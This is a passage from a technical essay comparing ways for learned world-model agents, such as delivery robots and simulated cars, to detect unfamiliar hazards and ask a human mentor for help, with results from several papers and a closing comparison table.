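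An estimator gets no labels from a catastrophe that never happened in training. If every label is 1, the training loss reduces to −log Z, which is lowest when Z is 1 everywhere. An estimator trained on the delivery robot's quiet days would therefore predict survival in every situation it trained on, and nothing in its training would lower the estimate for a van. Engineers can add simulated crashes or other robots' accidents to the training data, but these cover only hazards that somebody has thought of or already suffered.

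### Where the labels enter the training

Labels aren't enough if they barely affect the encoder. Mootz and colleagues used the same failure labels in three ways. They trained a classifier on the features of the already trained world model (the learned model the planner uses to predict what its actions will do), added the labels to the world model's training, and trained a separate safety encoder on the labels alone. They used each resulting classifier as a filter that refuses actions it rates as dangerous and brakes instead. The researchers set the thresholds so that each filter would accept about 2% of dangerous actions.

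| Source of the features | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Block collisions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 30.2% | 15.3% |
| World model trained with labels | 10% | 31.8% | 11.6% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16.1% | 2.9% |

The last column shows that a filter can meet its overall target and still miss many hazards of one kind. The first filter met its 2% target mainly by catching collisions with walls, which depend on the ball's own position and speed, but it let through 15.3% of the dangerous actions that involved the block.

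Aliasing also causes false alarms. Mootz and colleagues divide the features and actions into cells and suppose that a filter makes one decision per cell. Such a filter can't refuse a dangerous action without refusing every safe action in the same cell. For the world model, 96–97% of safe actions shared a cell with a dangerous one, compared with 44–46% for the safety encoder. The shares depend on the number of cells, but the safety encoder's was the lowest at every setting they tried.

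Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, and 11% of episodes ended in a collision with the block. The filter on the world model's features cut those collisions to 3%, but the planner then reached only 39% of goals. With the safety encoder, the planner reached 72% of goals and hit the block in 1% of episodes. However, it hit walls in 6% of episodes, compared with 1% or less with the other filters.

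This is good evidence for training a safety encoder separately, but it comes from one maze with a block that never moved. Part of the advantage may also come from features that are easier for the classifier to use. The same classifier rejected more safe actions when given the true positions of the ball and the block (25.9%) than when given the safety encoder's features.

### Separate features for uncontrollable things

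A world model can instead learn separate features for uncontrollable things, without labels. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes one with three branches. The first predicts controllable features from the agent's actions and is trained with an inverse loss. The second predicts uncontrollable features without using the actions, and the third represents the static background. The branches are trained to reconstruct the image together, which encourages the second branch to represent other vehicles. In a driving simulator, the agent uses this branch to predict future traffic and takes the prediction into account when choosing its action.

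The agent earned much more reward than one built on DreamerV2, a leading world model of the time. Its performance fell when the researchers removed the preview of future traffic or the inverse loss. However, the preview covered only five states. If each state is one of the simulator's 0.05-second steps, the last is only 0.2 seconds ahead. A preview that short can help an agent steer, but a mentor needs one of several seconds.

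Pan and colleagues also had to decide in advance whether to use the uncontrollable features. In tasks where a video played in the background, they trained the branch that represented these features and then discarded it, but in traffic they used it. They acknowledge that the right design depends on prior knowledge of the environment. The branches also did not fully separate controllable from uncontrollable features. The camera sat on the agent's car, so steering changed how other vehicles appeared, and both branches represented those vehicles.

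*Denoised MDPs* goes further and deliberately discards uncontrollable features. Wang, Du and colleagues argue that an agent can ignore a feature that evolves on its own, doesn't influence what the agent controls, and affects reward only through a separate added term. For example, if a person wants sunlight in a room, the weather changes how much light comes in, but opening the curtains is best in any weather. They warn that some uncontrollable features do matter, such as wind to a sailor and traffic lights to a driver.

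A short calculation shows that a van fails the condition on reward. Suppose the robot and the van can each be on the left or the right, and the robot loses 1 if both are on the same side. If the reward were a part a for the robot plus a part b for the van, the two collisions would give

[a(left) + b(left)] + [a(right) + b(right)] = −2

and the two safe cases would give

[a(left) + b(right)] + [a(right) + b(left)] = 0

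Both lines add up the same four numbers, so they must have the same total. The van's effect on reward therefore isn't additive, and the method should keep the van among the useful features. In practice it may not, because training penalises all information kept in those features, and collisions may be too rare to outweigh the penalty.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, reject the conclusion that only controllable features matter. They argue that an agent needs everything that affects its reward, such as surrounding vehicles. This conflicts with *Denoised MDPs* less than it seems to, since vehicles that can hit the agent don't meet the conditions in that paper. Their stronger objection is that the world rarely divides into independent parts. When a driver cuts in, other drivers must yield or block, so their cars are neither fully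 controllable nor independent.

*CF-JEPA*, published in October 2026, separates the two kinds of features without redrawing the picture. Its loss has four terms:

L = L_fwd + α L_inv + β L_adv + γ L_SIGReg

L_fwd is the error in predicting the next features, where only the prediction of the controllable part uses the action. L_inv is the inverse loss on the controllable part. L_adv comes from a model that guesses the action from the uncontrollable part, and the encoder learns to make those guesses fail. L_SIGReg spreads the features out so they don't all become the same. Here γ is only a weight, like α and β.

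In the sliding-rectangle tests, *CF-JEPA* succeeded on 48% of arm-reaching attempts and 57% of block-pushing attempts, where the method of Ivashkov and colleagues fell to 10% and 27%. The separation lowers performance when there are no distractors. In that case, a model without any inverse loss succeeded on 86% of reaching attempts and 96% of block-pushing attempts, compared with 61% and 78% for *CF-JEPA*.

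*CF-JEPA* plans only with the controllable features, but an engineer could compute a second novelty score on the other 64. If those features encode the van, the second score could rise well before contact. It would also rise for a new kind of distractor, because the loss sorts features by controllability, not danger.

The content of the 64 features depends on the training scenes. In the block-pushing task without rectangles, everything in view was controllable, and the researchers suspect that useful information about the block ended up in the uncontrollable part. A robot trained in an empty yard could similarly fill those features with information about things it controls, and not learn to represent a van.

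Two separate scores would also miss unfamiliar combinations. Suppose a robot and a forklift visited every part of a narrow corridor in training but always stayed at least four metres apart, and now they are one metre apart. Each position is familiar, so both scores are zero. A single distance over both positions works better. The nearest stored pair has the robot 1.5 metres further back and the forklift 1.5 metres further forward, so the score is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1. However, the agent then has to become familiar with combinations of positions, and there are far more of those than individual positions.

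### Asking about danger as well as novelty

All these features still feed a score that measures unfamiliarity. An agent can also ask for help when it predicts trouble in a familiar situation. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, gave a robot that learns by imitation two reasons to ask. The first is novelty, which they measure by how much several copies of the policy disagree about the next action. The second is risk:

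Risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Q is the estimated chance that the robot will reach its goal from its current state, with later success counting for less. The robot asks for help when either number exceeds its threshold. The user chooses how often the robot may ask, for example on 1% of steps, and the method sets both thresholds from the scores of earlier states.

In a simulated task, the robot had to thread a ring onto a peg. After training with both the novelty and risk criteria, it succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 for either alone. With help available, it succeeded in all 20 attempts, compared with 18 for novelty alone and 12 for risk alone. Each criterion has its own threshold, so together they can exceed the budget. With a budget of 1%, novelty triggered a request on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. Even so, when help was available, the robot asked no more often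 than with novelty alone, averaging 1.35 requests per successful attempt compared with 1.39.

Hoque and colleagues say that the risk estimate is reliable only near states the robot trained on. The method therefore relies on the novelty score to detect an unfamiliar van, and that score has all the weaknesses of its features. In the ring task, the state consisted of the robot's joint angles and the ring's position, so neither the risk estimate nor the novelty score could reflect anything else in the room. The risk estimate also covers only failure at the task, so a robot that threads the ring while hitting a bystander counts as low risk.

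**Time to contact.** A simpler measure of danger needs no training data. An object of width W at distance x takes up an angle of about θ = W/x in the picture. If it approaches at speed v, the angle grows at the rate Wv/x², so

θ / (growth rate of θ) = x / v

The right-hand side is the time until contact at constant speed. The agent can compute it without knowing the object's type, size or distance, so it works for a kind of vehicle the agent has never encountered.

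Time to contact is hard to estimate precisely from how fast an object grows in the image. Suppose a van two metres wide is 105 metres away, closing at 30 metres per second, and the camera has 1,000 pixels across a 60-degree view. The van is about 18 pixels wide and grows by about half a pixel in a tenth of a second. An error of half a pixel in measuring that growth could hide the approach or halve the estimated time. In the 64-pixel images that many of these experiments use, the van would be only about one pixel wide. Time to contact also gives no warning of a red light, an icy patch or a van hidden behind a corner, and it can raise a false alarm for a parked car on the outside of a bend.

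**Safety filters on learned world models.** The filters in the maze experiment judge one action and the braking that follows. Others look further ahead by imagining the future in a world model. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, use a safety value V:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}

Here z is the present features, z′ is the predicted next features, and ℓ is negative in a failure. V is negative when the model predicts failure even if the robot always takes its safest action. Ideally, V would turn negative at the start of an inevitable collision state, which for the car approaching the barrier is 25 metres from it. To leave a mentor time to answer, the engineer would have to check V at the position the car will have reached when the answer arrives.

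The world model may be wrong about situations missing from its data. In one example, an imagined car drove into a region the model had never seen, and the model placed it back somewhere familiar and safe. Seo and colleagues therefore train several predictors and treat strong disagreement between them as a failure too. They tested this on a simulated car whose training data included no driving in the danger zone, and the filter identified 95% of unsafe states. When the filter judged predicted features only by how common they were, it identified 56%, because the model had turned unfamiliar futures into familiar features.

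In a task where a robot arm pulls a block out of a stack, the new filter reduced failures to 20%, from 41% without a filter. A filter that considered only known kinds of failure reduced them to 30%. But the new filter overrode 38% of actions, compared with 7% for the simpler one, and left 8% of attempts unfinished instead of 1%.

These failures all began with the robot's own actions. Seo and colleagues assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while the robot works. An unexpected van would violate that assumption.

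*When World Models Lie* (2026) makes a filter more cautious as the gap grows between the features the model predicted and those the robot then observes. This could help if the features represent a van but the model predicts it badly. If the features leave the van out, it produces no gap before contact, as with the curiosity reward.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) describes a safety filter that steers a real walking robot around obstacles, with versions that use a camera, a laser scanner or both. Its world model is trained to reconstruct the camera image, which favours features that represent the obstacles.

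### Counting the false alarms

A score that responds to uncontrollable things will also respond to harmless ones, which are far more common than hazards. Suppose 1,000 harmless moving objects pass the agent every hour and the score wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The mentor gets one needless request an hour. If a hazard appears once in 1,000 hours, the mentor gets 1,000 needless requests for each justified one, even if the score catches every hazard. To reduce that to one needless request for each justified one, the score would have to flag no more than one in a million harmless objects.

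Even the 0.1% rate is hard to achieve. If an object stays in view for 50 frames and the errors are independent, the score can wrongly flag at most about 0.002% of frames to meet it, which is 1/500 of the 1% rate in the earlier examples.

One request an hour is a light load for a mentor with a single robot. A fleet of 3,000 cars, with 70 helpers as at Waymo, would produce 3,000 needless requests an hour, or 50 a minute. That is well below the 210 a minute the helpers could handle, but each helper would get about 43 an hour and see a real hazard only once in about 23 hours of work. After a thousand false alarms in a row, a helper may well answer the next request carelessly.

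A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it rejects 99% of the harmless objects that the first score flags and passes 95% of the real hazards, the number of needless requests for each needed one falls from 1,000 to about 10.5. However, a danger estimate trained on past failures may reject an unfamiliar hazard because its training data has no label for it, and the system would then not ask for help in the situation the novelty score was meant to catch. Time to contact avoids this problem but misses anything that isn't visibly approaching. Asking for help when either score is high, as *ThriftyDAgger* does, catches more hazards, but two scores that each flag 0.1% of harmless objects can produce up to 2,000 needless requests for each needed one.

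| Method | Evidence | Hazards it can still miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Kept every patch in Pendharkar's test | Those that cover few pixels | Responds to distractors |
| Feature prediction with an inverse loss | Lost a visible block in the maze of Mootz and colleagues | Even still, predictable objects | Refused 30% of safe actions when used as a filter |
| Distance-preserving encoder | Lower bound on the score | Those that barely change the picture | Every visible change counts |
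| Reward-based bisimulation | Distance of γⁿ at n steps from a collision | Those that never cost reward in training | Hard to compute in full |
| Survival estimate | Longer survival in all 12 tasks of Li and colleagues | Those that never caused a failure in training | Needs failures to learn from |
| Separate safety encoder | Told apart 86% of scene pairs | Kinds of failure without labels | Refused 16% of safe actions |
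| Separate uncontrollable features | More driving reward for Pan and colleagues | Unfamiliar combinations, if scored separately | Responds to new distractors |
| Novelty or risk | 73% success, against 49% for either alone | Unfamiliar ones outside the novelty score's features | Combined requests can exceed the budget |
| Time to contact | Geometry | Hidden ones, icy patches and red lights | Needs sharp pictures |
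| Safety filter with uncertainty | Failures cut from 41% to 20% | Unknown disturbances from outside | Overrode 38% of actions |
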